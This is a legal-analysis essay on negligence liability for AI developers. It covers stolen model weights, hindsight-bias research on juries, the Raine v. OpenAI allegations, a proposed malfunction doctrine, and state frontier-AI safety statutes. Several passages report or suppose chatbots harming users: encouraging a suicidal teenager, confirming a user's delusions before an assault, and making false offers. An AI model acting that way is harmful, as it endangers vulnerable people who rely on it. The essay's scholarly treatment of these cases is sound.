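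They may not be enough for all the other duties he suggests borrowing. He would consider similar duties for agents that publish private information, gain unauthorised access to databases without damaging them, or make customers an offer the business can refuse to honour. The Hangzhou chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan, which did not bind the company, resembles the last case. American law currently requires recklessness for publishing private facts, so a duty based on ordinary carelessness would hold a developer to a stricter standard than a newspaper. He calls his proposals modest extensions of existing law. That is fair for the duty concerning fraud, but each further extension looks more like a matter for legislatures.

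Some scholars would fill the same gaps with vicarious liability, treating the AI agent as an employee so that the company pays for its wrongs as an employer pays for its workers' wrongs. Ramakrishnan objects that liability would then depend on whether the model, rather than the company, behaved badly. If a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible because it relied on a bad database, one could say that the model behaved reasonably, but the company that chose the database should not escape liability for that reason. An employer's responsibility also ends when the worker goes to work for somebody else, so vicarious liability would not cover a model that strangers had downloaded.

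### Models that never reach a customer

Several of the worst accidents people fear would involve no sale or commercial distribution, so products liability would not cover them. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that keeps its newest model in-house and uses it to sell its other products on online message boards. In one conversation the model confirms a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The brother has no products liability claim, but he can sue for negligence because he was physically hurt and the risk was foreseeable.

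The same reasoning covers stolen weights. If a developer protects a dangerous model so badly that an employee can copy it and use it to kill people, the developer was careless in how it stored the model. Weights can also be stolen while a company is moving them. OpenAI staff, accompanied by armed guards, once delivered a model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal cases. If a developer sent a dangerous model to a government laboratory without proper protection and a foreign state intercepted it, the victims could sue for negligence but not under products liability. The same would be true if the developer gave a copy to a testing company without checking that its staff were trustworthy.

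Courts have sometimes extended products liability to leased and lent goods, but only for businesses in a commercial chain of supply. A company whose model is stolen has not supplied it to anyone.

Negligence claims over stolen weights would still face obstacles. Courts sometimes hold that a defendant had no duty to prevent a stranger's crime. They are less likely to do so when someone steals a dangerous thing from the defendant and the harm is both highly foreseeable and very severe, as with the anthrax in *Stevens*. A model that can help make a biological weapon would probably fit that description, but one that can only write convincing phishing emails might not.

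The victims would also have to prove that better security would have stopped the theft. It is reasonable to expect a developer to stop a disgruntled employee from taking a copy of the model. It is much less clear that the developer must be able to keep out a foreign intelligence service, but a jury might decide that a company unable to do so should not have built a model that others would want to steal.

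## Hindsight, proof and the burden on the injured party

Jurors who judge a developer's security, testing or release date already know how things turned out, so they may be too hard on a developer that was careful. The company holds the records of its decisions, so the injured person's lawyers often know little beyond the outcome. A careless developer may therefore escape liability because nobody can prove what it did.

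A safety decision can end well or badly whether or not the company took care. Suppose a company spends three months testing a chatbot on medical questions, pays outside doctors to review its answers and first releases it to a single clinic. A year later the chatbot misreads a rare combination of symptoms, and a patient dies. A rival skips the doctors' review to release its chatbot a week earlier, and by luck no patient relies on a dangerous answer. Negligence law should excuse the first company and blame its rival, but the rival will never face a jury because it has hurt nobody.

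### Jurors who know the outcome

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable once one knows it happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) studied its effect on negligence verdicts in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city's new drawbridge. The city could keep an operator there through the winter, when no boats ran, to raise the bridge if ice or debris began to dam the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring one made sense only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. The recording explained this threshold, so the students only had to estimate the chance.

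One group heard a planning committee discuss whether to hire the operator. Another heard a trial held after the city had decided against it. A barge and ice had lodged under the bridge in the first winter, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. The witnesses gave nearly the same evidence in both versions. A meteorologist said that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but had never risen as high as the new bridge. The last group heard the same trial with a warning. The judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently, and the city's lawyer made a similar appeal.

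Of the 25 students at the committee hearing, 6 (24%) would have hired the operator. Of the 26 who heard the ordinary trial, 15 (57.7%) held the city responsible for the flood, as did 14 of the 25 (56%) who heard the trial with the warning. Most of the students at the trials therefore blamed the city for not hiring the operator, although about three quarters of those at the hearing had made the same choice.

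Kamin and Rachlinski list several reasons for caution. The students judged alone, without a jury's discussion, and were not told that the plaintiff has the burden of proof, an instruction that would have helped the city. A trial also invites people to assign blame in a way that a committee hearing does not. However, the students at the trials gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, as expected if hindsight had changed their view of the risk. But some may have first decided who should pay and then picked an estimate above or below 10% to match.

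The groups were also small. The gap between the hearing and the trials is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it, but with about 25 students in each trial group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a drop of 15 or 20 percentage points in findings of liability due to a warning. It is good evidence that a warning does not eliminate hindsight bias, but only weak evidence that warnings have no effect.

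Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings. Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies of surgeons and physicians, and an experiment by Casper, Benedict and Perry (1989) on police searches. The legality of a search does not depend on what the police find, yet both students and adults called for jury service sympathised more with the person searched when the police had found nothing. Later experiments on negligence have shown the same bias, which tends to grow with the severity of the harm. Even a careful developer may therefore be judged harshly if its model has contributed to a disaster.

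Judges seem less prone than jurors to hindsight bias and mistakes about risk, though they are not immune. The psychologist Reid Hastie and the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave people the same facts about a railway and told only some of them that an accident had followed. Hindsight influenced judges less than mock jurors. *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (Viscusi 2000) compared almost 500 citizens eligible for jury service with a sample of state judges. The judges made fewer mistakes about risk, and the citizens' mistakes were particularly large when a large loss had a small probability, as in the AI accidents that worry people most.

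Hastie and Viscusi concluded that juries are poor at setting punitive damages. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, considers their case for change a failure. One can doubt the proposed reform and still accept that hindsight bias exists. Jurors at a real trial hear days of evidence about what the defendant knew, which helps them set aside the outcome. People who read a short description of an accident don't have that help.

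### Written risk assessments in front of a jury

Plaintiffs' lawyers have effectively used companies' written comparisons of safety and cost against them. In the 1970s Ford estimated that a design change to reduce fuel fires would cost $137.5 million and bring benefits of $49.6 million. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, explains that the company valued each death by burning at $200,000, roughly what courts awarded to families. Ford had prepared the figures for a proposed regulation, and they did not concern rear-end collisions. Lawyers nevertheless used them in the litigation over the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire in such collisions, as proof that Ford callously disregarded life.

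In 1973 a General Motors engineer estimated that preventing all fuel fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. A drunk driver later hit a Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and six people suffered severe burns. The plaintiffs argued that moving the fuel tank would have removed the danger for $8.59 per car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, and one juror told reporters she or he felt that people were "just like numbers" to the company. The trial judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

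Viscusi thinks the jurors based their figure on irrelevant things, such as the company's advertising budget. He also thinks General Motors badly miscalculated. At $7 million per life, the value economists used at the time of the trial, moving the tank was worth about $77 per car, nine times its cost. The jurors may therefore have been right that the company made a bad decision, but the verdict cannot show whether they were punishing that decision or the calculation behind it.

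Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) reports an experiment on whether jurors treat a sound risk analysis as reckless in itself. He gave 489 jury-eligible citizens descriptions of a carmaker that had left out a safer electrical system. The system would have cost $40 million, or $400 per car, and prevented ten expected deaths. The descriptions differed in what the company had done beforehand. All participants read that a court had already awarded compensation and that the company had since changed the design, then decided whether to add punitive damages and how much. In a follow-up with 206 more people, Viscusi tried two ways of making the company look better.

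| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| An analysis valuing each life at $800,000, the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| An analysis valuing each life at $3 million, the government's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Sequel: an engineer's analysis that played no part in the decision | 89% | $3 million |
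| Sequel: an analysis, with an account of other safety improvements that such analyses had produced | 76% | $1 million |

At the government's figure of $3 million per life, the ten lives were worth $30 million, less than the $40 million the change would have cost. A jury that followed the Hand formula would not have found the company negligent, yet this company received the largest punishment. Viscusi's explanation is that people anchored on the $3 million and felt they had to exceed it to make the company care more.

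MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought that the result should surprise nobody after the outcry over the Pinto. It may reflect a moral belief rather than a mistake about risk. Many people believe that someone who knows others will die and decides in writing not to pay to save them is worse than someone who never thought about it. That belief makes sense for an individual who could easily have prevented a particular death, but less sense for a carmaker choosing a design for 100,000 cars, because some people will die in any car it could sell. A rule that treats ignorance as the lesser fault would also reward the less careful company.

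The experiment has limits, since the participants read a short description alone and heard no defence witnesses. But it suggests that a developer gains little protection by not doing an assessment, because 85% of participants wanted to punish the company that had done none.

What a developer writes may matter more. Suppose it records that four more weeks of testing would cost $20 million and would probably reveal nothing, so it will release the model on time. If the document compares that cost with the damages the company expects to pay, as Ford's did, the analysis is economically unsound and would badly hurt the company in court, because it leaves out most of what the victims would lose. An assessment should use the values for life and injury that regulators use, cover harm to people who aren't customers, and state how uncertain its probabilities are. It should also record which safety work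 the company did with the time and money instead, since such explanations produced the mildest reaction in Viscusi's experiments. None of this would or should make a reckless release look reasonable.

Viscusi suspects that such verdicts led carmakers to stop analysing safety, and he proposes a legal protection for analyses that follow the federal government's procedures and use the value it assigns to a life. If the analysis showed that a safety measure was not worth its cost, the company could show the analysis to the jury, but the plaintiff could not introduce it. If the measure was worth its cost and the company left it out anyway, the analysis would have no protection.

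The proposal could work for car design, where engineers have decades of crash statistics. An AI developer has no such record from which to calculate the chance of an accident, so it could choose a low probability, conclude that the precaution was not worthwhile and keep the document from the plaintiff. The proposal would be safer if an independent body had to approve the probabilities. Viscusi suggests that the Transportation Department could review and approve carmakers' analyses, but no agency yet does this for AI developers' estimates.

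### Reducing the effect of hindsight

The law already requires jurors to judge a developer by what was foreseeable before the harm, but getting them to do so is difficult. *Hindsight Bias*, a post on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, suggests telling jurors to work out what experts knew and did at the time, without reference to what people know now. That is clearer than a general warning about hindsight, but it still depends on jurors being able to put the accident out of their minds.

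Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the more successful techniques for reducing hindsight bias gave participants a task, either writing down why events might have turned out differently or listing the facts that supported each possible outcome. Courts could give jurors a similar task through a special verdict form, which sets out questions for them to answer in order. In an AI case, the form might require jurors to list what the tests had shown by the release date and which other dangers the company was working on, before they decide whether it had been careful.

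Documents from before the accident would help jurors resist hindsight more than any instruction. If outside testers examined the model and advised against release, the jurors don't have to imagine how the danger looked at the time. If the testers recommended release, the developer has good evidence that releasing the model seemed reasonable then, provided the testers were free to advise against it.

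A judge can also appoint a neutral expert. But experts know the outcome too, and the studies of surgeons and physicians suggest that training does not protect them from hindsight bias. A court could reduce this problem by giving the expert the company's records up to the release date, without mentioning the accident, and asking whether the model was ready. That would be possible for an obscure failure at a factory but much harder for a widely reported death, because the expert would probably already know about it.

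Another suggestion is to hide the outcome from the jury. Courts quite often split trials so that jurors decide liability before they hear about the victim's injuries, and some research suggests that this makes them less inclined to blame the defendant. But those jurors still know that there was an accident. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to keep even that from jurors deciding negligence. They think it might be the only complete cure for hindsight bias, but they call it unprecedented and the practical difficulties enormous. Jurors would certainly wonder why they were being asked to judge a company's testing schedule.

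### Deference to business decisions

When shareholders sue a company's directors over a decision that lost money, American courts avoid hindsight by applying the well-established business judgment rule. They presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the shareholders rebut this presumption, the court does not consider whether the decision was wise. The rule excuses a poor decision more readily than a careless process. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's highest court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a meeting of about two hours, without having read the agreement.

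*Heuristics and Biases in the Courts* (Rachlinski, 2000) asks whether courts have ignored people's predictable errors of judgement or adapted to them. The business judgment rule looks like an adaptation. Applied to AI, it would let a jury examine whether the developer had tested the model, listened to objections from its own staff and given the decision enough time. If the developer had done so, the jury could not decide that releasing the model was a mistake.

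This would spare jurors the question on which hindsight misleads them most, but the reasons for deferring to directors do not apply when the people at risk are strangers to the company. Shareholders chose to invest, can spread their money over many companies and share the profits when a risk pays off, so they may want directors to be bold. Suppose a release has a 90% chance of earning the company $100 million and a 10% chance of doing $2 billion of harm to people outside it. If the company will not have to pay for that harm, the release is worth $90 million on average to its shareholders, and approving it is a sound business judgement. The outsiders lose $200 million on average and gain nothing.

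Corporate law becomes less deferential to directors when a company neglects the danger to its customers. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the shareholder had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. But the claim was that no system existed, and the court did not review how well a working system had weighed the risks.

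A better approach would borrow the rule's attention to process but not its deference. A developer can already show a jury how it reached its decision, and a thorough process should count strongly in its favour when the experts disagree. The jury should still be free to find that the developer took a risk with other people's lives that it had no right to take, even if it listened to everyone first.

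### Evidence inside the company

The injured person's more basic problem is finding out how the developer made its decision. She may know only what the chatbot wrote. She cannot demand the company's records until her claim survives a motion to dismiss. The lawyers who asked the California courts to coordinate the suits against OpenAI expected terabytes of electronic records and numerous expert witnesses.

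The injured party also needs someone who can explain the records to a jury, and Ramakrishnan doubts that there are enough independent experts. Former employees of the leading developers founded many of the organisations that test models for dangerous abilities. He thinks it reasonable to assume that many of these founders still own shares or options in those companies and have friends there. The organisations also rely on the developers for access to new models, and might lose it if they testified for a plaintiff. University researchers face a different pressure, because industry largely determines which research questions count as important.

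These ties don't make an expert dishonest, and some people who left a developer over safety concerns may be eager to testify. But a plaintiff with a small claim cannot spend long looking for an expert. *Walters*, in which the radio host offered no expert to answer OpenAI's, shows how much one unopposed witness can matter.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court in August 2025. Their complaint contains the most specific public allegation so far about how a developer decided to release a model. According to Ramakrishnan, they allege that the chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of GPT-4o to May 13, 2024, to beat Google's Gemini by a day. They say this "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week", and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for adversarial testing.

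No court has found that any of this happened. Several later complaints against OpenAI repeat the allegation, but that does not corroborate it. One of them, brought for the estate of Suzanne Adams, also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

OpenAI has denied responsibility and defended its testing. In its formal answer in November 2025, it blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), OpenAI's filings in the coordinated cases describe ChatGPT as a "software based service" rather than a product.

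If the allegation is true, it would be strong evidence of carelessness, because OpenAI's own plan would show how much testing its staff had thought necessary. It would not decide the case, because OpenAI could try to prove that a week of work by a large team covered more than months of work by a small one would have. The parents would also have to show that the omitted testing would have made a difference. If the plan covered only short exchanges, the full programme might have missed a danger that arose over months of conversation. Discovery would probably settle these points by showing whether a written plan exists.

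The case is now one of twelve coordinated before a single judge as California Judicial Council proceeding number 5431. Seven sets of plaintiffs asked in November 2025 for their suits to be coordinated with the Raines'. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of those eight suits concerned deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, granted the request and added four more suits. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam Raine's father and the bank acting for Adams's estate opposed it.

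Coordination lets the families share the cost of experts and examine OpenAI's records once instead of twelve times, but it also delays individual suits. The order stayed all twelve until a trial judge was assigned and barred discovery motions in the meantime, although the parties still had to confer about existing disputes over evidence. The Raines' suit, the oldest of the twelve, had the most to lose from a pause.

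The coordination order did not decide whether OpenAI took enough care. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, stresses that coordination does not address the merits and that companies can still dispute duty, injury and causation. In late May 2026, the National Law Review still described the main legal questions as open.

Meanwhile the number of suits has grown. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more in San Francisco on October 16, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week. The states' suits rest on different law, but attorneys general have powers families lack to demand documents, and what they uncover may be used in the families' cases.

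### When the accident is the evidence

Negligence law has a rule for plaintiffs who cannot find out what went wrong. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool and hit a man in the street. He could not say who had dropped it or how, but the judges let him win because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. The rule is called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

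*Res ipsa loquitur* affects the burden of production, the plaintiff's duty to offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in her favour. If she does not, the judge ends the case. When the rule applies, the accident itself is enough evidence, so the case goes to the jury, which may infer carelessness but does not have to. In most states the plaintiff keeps the burden of persuasion, so she still loses if the jurors think care and carelessness equally likely.

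American courts state the conditions in two main ways. The older version requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this helps little with AI, because control does not distinguish accidents that suggest a careless developer from those that don't. The Third Restatement's version requires a type of accident that ordinarily results from negligence by a class of people that includes the defendant. He considers this more useful but wants a more specific rule, so that judges and lawyers can tell in advance which AI failures qualify.

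### A malfunction doctrine for AI

Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine for negligence claims against AI developers. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the plaintiff would not need expert testimony or any other evidence that the developer was careless. Products liability law in many states already has a similar rule, under which a clear malfunction is enough evidence of a defect for the case to reach a jury.

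He offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it does something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort had a person done it, such as encouraging someone to kill himself. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation of its users or other people. A chatbot that confirms an obviously psychotic user's belief that his family is plotting to murder him would qualify under the second definition and might under the first.

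The doctrine could take a weak or a strong form. In the weak form, which Ramakrishnan develops in detail, proof of the malfunction would be enough to send the case to the jury, which would decide whether to infer carelessness. In the strong form, the judge would tell the jurors to find for the plaintiff unless the developer proved that it had probably taken reasonable care. If the evidence were evenly balanced, the developer would win under the weak form and lose under the strong one. In both forms, the plaintiff would have to prove that the malfunction caused her injury.

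His main argument is that an egregious malfunction implies that the developer either omitted a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. The doctrine would also help people who have a good claim but cannot find or afford an expert. Since most claims settle, its main effect would be to increase what developers offer to avoid a trial.

An accident is weaker evidence of carelessness the more often careful developers have the same accident. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 model releases are careless. If 20% of the careless releases and 1% of the careful ones lead to a certain accident, there will be 20 accidents from careless releases and 9 from careful ones. Someone who knows only that the accident happened can reasonably conclude that the developer was probably careless. If 10% of careful releases lead to the accident, there will be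 90 accidents from careful releases, and only about 18% of all the accidents will come from careless ones.

Nobody has these figures for AI. Weil's argument that current science cannot prevent some failures implies that careful developers have many accidents, which would make the inference weak. The large number of users weakens it further. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users. If each had one conversation a week and only one in 100 million went terribly wrong, there would be about seven such failures every week. The company would know that a few were happening, so Ramakrishnan's second possibility would always be true, but knowing that a small risk remains is not negligence. A single bad answer is therefore poor evidence of carelessness. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager over several months is much better evidence, because the company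 had many chances to notice and its safeguards failed each time.

Hindsight bias makes the same calculation harder. Under a malfunction doctrine, jurors may reason from the outcome back to the decision, the same step that led Kamin and Rachlinski's students to overestimate the chance of a flood. The weak form limits the effect of this bias, since a developer with good records can rebut the inference and a judge can still overturn a verdict that no reasonable jury could reach. The strong form would require the developer to persuade jurors who already know that someone died. It is easier to justify when the developer never recorded its testing or has lost the records, because the developer is then responsible for the missing evidence.

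Some scholars object that easier proof would make lawsuits less informative. If plaintiffs have to prove carelessness, their lawyers dig up internal documents, which can embarrass a company and alert regulators. Private suits over cars have helped start recalls this way. Ramakrishnan accepts the point but thinks it is wrong to make an injured person with a good claim pay for an investigation on the public's behalf. He adds that plaintiffs would still have a strong reason to investigate, because punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved. The Raines, for example, could reach a jury under the weak form with only their son's conversations with ChatGPT, but they would still want to prove that OpenAI had cut months of testing to a week.

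## Statutes that set, presume or displace reasonable care

A legislature can change the burden of proof, or the standard of care itself, with one statute, whereas judges could take decades to settle a malfunction doctrine. Some of the bills that American legislators have introduced since 2024 write the duty of reasonable care into law, and some only require developers to publish safety plans. Others protect developers that follow such plans, or let injured people win lawsuits without proving negligence.

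### SB 1047 and a statutory duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024) would have required developers of the largest models, mainly those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million to train, to take reasonable care. The duty concerned "critical harms", including mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

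Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to test the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not have released the model or used it for ordinary work inside the company if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

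SB 1047's standard was hardly new, because California's Civil Code already makes people liable for injuries they cause through a want of ordinary care. The bigger change was in who could sue, and when. A negligence claim requires damage, but SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue over a violation that posed an imminent threat to public safety and ask a judge to stop it. The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. The ban on unreasonably risky releases would also have forced courts to consider whether the company should have released the model, a question Weil expects them to avoid in ordinary negligence suits.

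The bill listed four considerations as "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of companies with comparably powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated and documented the risks.

Anthropic had argued for something like this in July 2024, when it asked legislators to rely more on liability after an accident and less on enforcement beforehand. Under its proposal, the quality of a company's safety plan would help show whether the company had been careful. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) objected to any approach that relies on negligence. He shares fathomai's worry about inexpert judges and juries, and adds that they would write the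 first real standards for AI on whatever subjects the first lawsuits happened to raise.

That complaint is fair about negligence law but weak against SB 1047, because Ball accepts that some form of tort liability almost certainly applies to developers already, and jurors in an ordinary case get no list of considerations. The comparison with rival companies deserves more criticism, because if every protocol in the industry were thin, a thin one would count as comparable. Only the words "not conclusive" would have let a jury decide that the whole industry had fallen behind, as Hand did about the tugs.

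Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objections were that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether they were used in risky ways, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

### Publishing a safety plan

California's next attempt left out the general duty. According to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, large developers must instead publish and implement a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and issue transparency reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services collects reports of serious incidents, and the attorney general can sue for penalties.

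New York's RAISE Act started out much closer to SB 1047. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). The text published by the New York State Senate also required developers to describe in detail how they tested for such a risk.

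Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on December 19, 2025, but only after lawmakers had promised to change it (National Law Review). She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It repealed the original article and replaced it with a law modeled on California's, without the ban on unreasonably risky deployments. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, so that a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat $3 million instead of $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*).

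The statement of purpose in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps a trace of the older approach. It says that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Courts use such statements to interpret a statute's other provisions but rarely to create a duty. A plaintiff could quote this statement to a jury, if the judge allowed it, but would still have to sue under ordinary negligence law.

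Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July (JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because companies release the same models everywhere. The laws' main obligations concern "catastrophic risk" and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The laws differ in some details, and the three states' courts treat violations of safety statutes differently.

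| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Usual effect of breaking a safety statute in a negligence suit | Carelessness presumed unless the defendant rebuts it | Carelessness established, if the statute imposes a specific duty | Evidence of carelessness |

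New York also forbids a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs (New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). In Illinois, which copied the idea, the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so it is closer to a registration than a licence. Neither state approves a model's safety before release. The New York law does not cover companies that only build applications on somebody else's model (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

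### When a developer breaks its own plan

Under negligence per se, violating a safety statute is itself a breach of the duty of care. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man drove a buggy at night without the lights that New York law required and died in a collision with a car. The state's highest court held that driving without the lights was negligence and that jurors could not excuse it as reasonable.

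The rule applies only if the statute aims to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner had failed to provide the pens that the law required for animals at sea, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the plaintiff lost because the requirement was meant to stop disease from spreading.

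Suppose a developer's published plan promises three months of testing to see whether its model helps people make biological weapons. The company stops after one month to meet a release date, and a criminal uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 60 people. The state laws address this kind of disaster. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and penalises them if they don't. The victims' families could therefore point to a violation of the statute as well as a broken promise.

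The families would still face two objections. First, the company would cite a clause in the Illinois act that rules out any private right to sue over violations. The families could reply that they are suing for negligence, which needs no new right, and that another clause preserves every remedy under existing law. The families have the better reading, at least if they want to use the violation as evidence, because the clause the company cites only bars suits over a violation alone and doesn't mention what jurors may hear in a negligence case.

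The other, more serious objection is that the company, rather than a legislature, chose the three months of testing. Negligence per se makes sense because legislators have already decided what care requires, such as lights on a buggy. A rival whose plan promised only "appropriate testing" could stop after a week without an obvious violation. A judge may well hesitate to treat the first company as automatically careless when it did more than the second. Even in New York, the most likely result is that the jury decides, with the broken plan as strong evidence of negligence.

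These laws are less useful to the people now suing over ChatGPT. The Florida State University shooting had far fewer than 50 victims, and most of the California suits concern one person's death or breakdown. A frontier developer's plan for catastrophic risks need not mention suicidal users. If a company promised to protect such users and broke the promise, their families could use that as evidence under the ordinary rule about company policies, without relying on these statutes.

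Illinois' audit requirement may help plaintiffs more than its penalties do. From 2028, an outside auditor must report each year on whether a large developer has substantially complied with its plan and describe any material deviations. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. An injured person's lawyers could learn of a deviation before filing suit, when they have no right to demand internal records. A clean report would not show that the plan was adequate, because the auditor checks whether the developer followed it.

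### Protection for developers that comply

A safe harbour protects a defendant from liability if it met stated conditions. Ball's proposal is the most developed one for AI. Under it, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could choose to join one. Each body would check its members at least once a year. In return, certified developers would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. The immunity would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or harm from a developer's own use of its models.

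Ball mainly argues that AI is becoming a platform for everything else, like electricity or the telephone network. People cannot sue a phone company because a swindler used its network to make calls. He also thinks that foreseeability, which normally limits negligence liability, will not limit it for AI. He imagines a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the person who sells the water should be liable for everything anyone later does with that intelligence.

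The comparison with the phone company is weaker than it looks because a phone line only carries a swindler's words, while a chatbot may write them, improve them and suggest the next victim. Ball also notes that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country, which AI developers are not. And negligence law doesn't make developers liable for every misuse, because the victim must prove that the developer was careless. A claim against the developer over the coding student who robs a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet would fail even without immunity.

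His more practical arguments are harder to dismiss. Plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on an Anthropic model. If Manus hurt someone, the easiest company for an American to sue would be Anthropic, even if it had little to do with the harm. One badly reasoned ruling could also disrupt the whole industry for months.

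Under Ball's proposal, victims of misuse would have to prove at least gross negligence, which is much more serious than ordinary carelessness. A family whose relative was shot might be left with only a claim against a gunman in prison. There would also be disputes over what counts as misuse. OpenAI blamed Adam Raine's death partly on his misuse of ChatGPT, and a certified company would have a strong reason to describe every such death that way.

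Companies might also look for the most lenient private body. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a careless body's licence, and every company it had certified would then lose protection. This gives companies a reason to avoid lax bodies, but he admits it is a blunt instrument. A commission may be reluctant to expose ten careful companies to lawsuits because an eleventh caused a disaster.

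Ball offers a softer version, in which certification creates a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care. Jurors would have to assume that it did unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Formally this changes little, because a negligence plaintiff already has to prove carelessness. The presumption would matter most when the accident is her only evidence. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would let her reach a jury on that evidence, but a presumption of care could keep her from doing so. The presumption would also let the company's lawyers tell jurors that the law presumes their client was careful.

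Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes a simpler arrangement in which companies that meet their industry's best practices would gain legal protection. A start-up with a better idea could ignore those practices and defend its approach in court. Ball warns that courts tend to erode such protections over time. Choi treats compliance with official standards as persuasive evidence of reasonable care rather than proof of it, so jurors could still decide that a standard was out of date.

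The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, proposed a broader liability shield. It covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model that committed what would be a crime without meaningful human intervention. A developer that had published a safety protocol, followed it before release and issued a transparency report would be liable only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, which critics called unusually permissive (PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, 2026).

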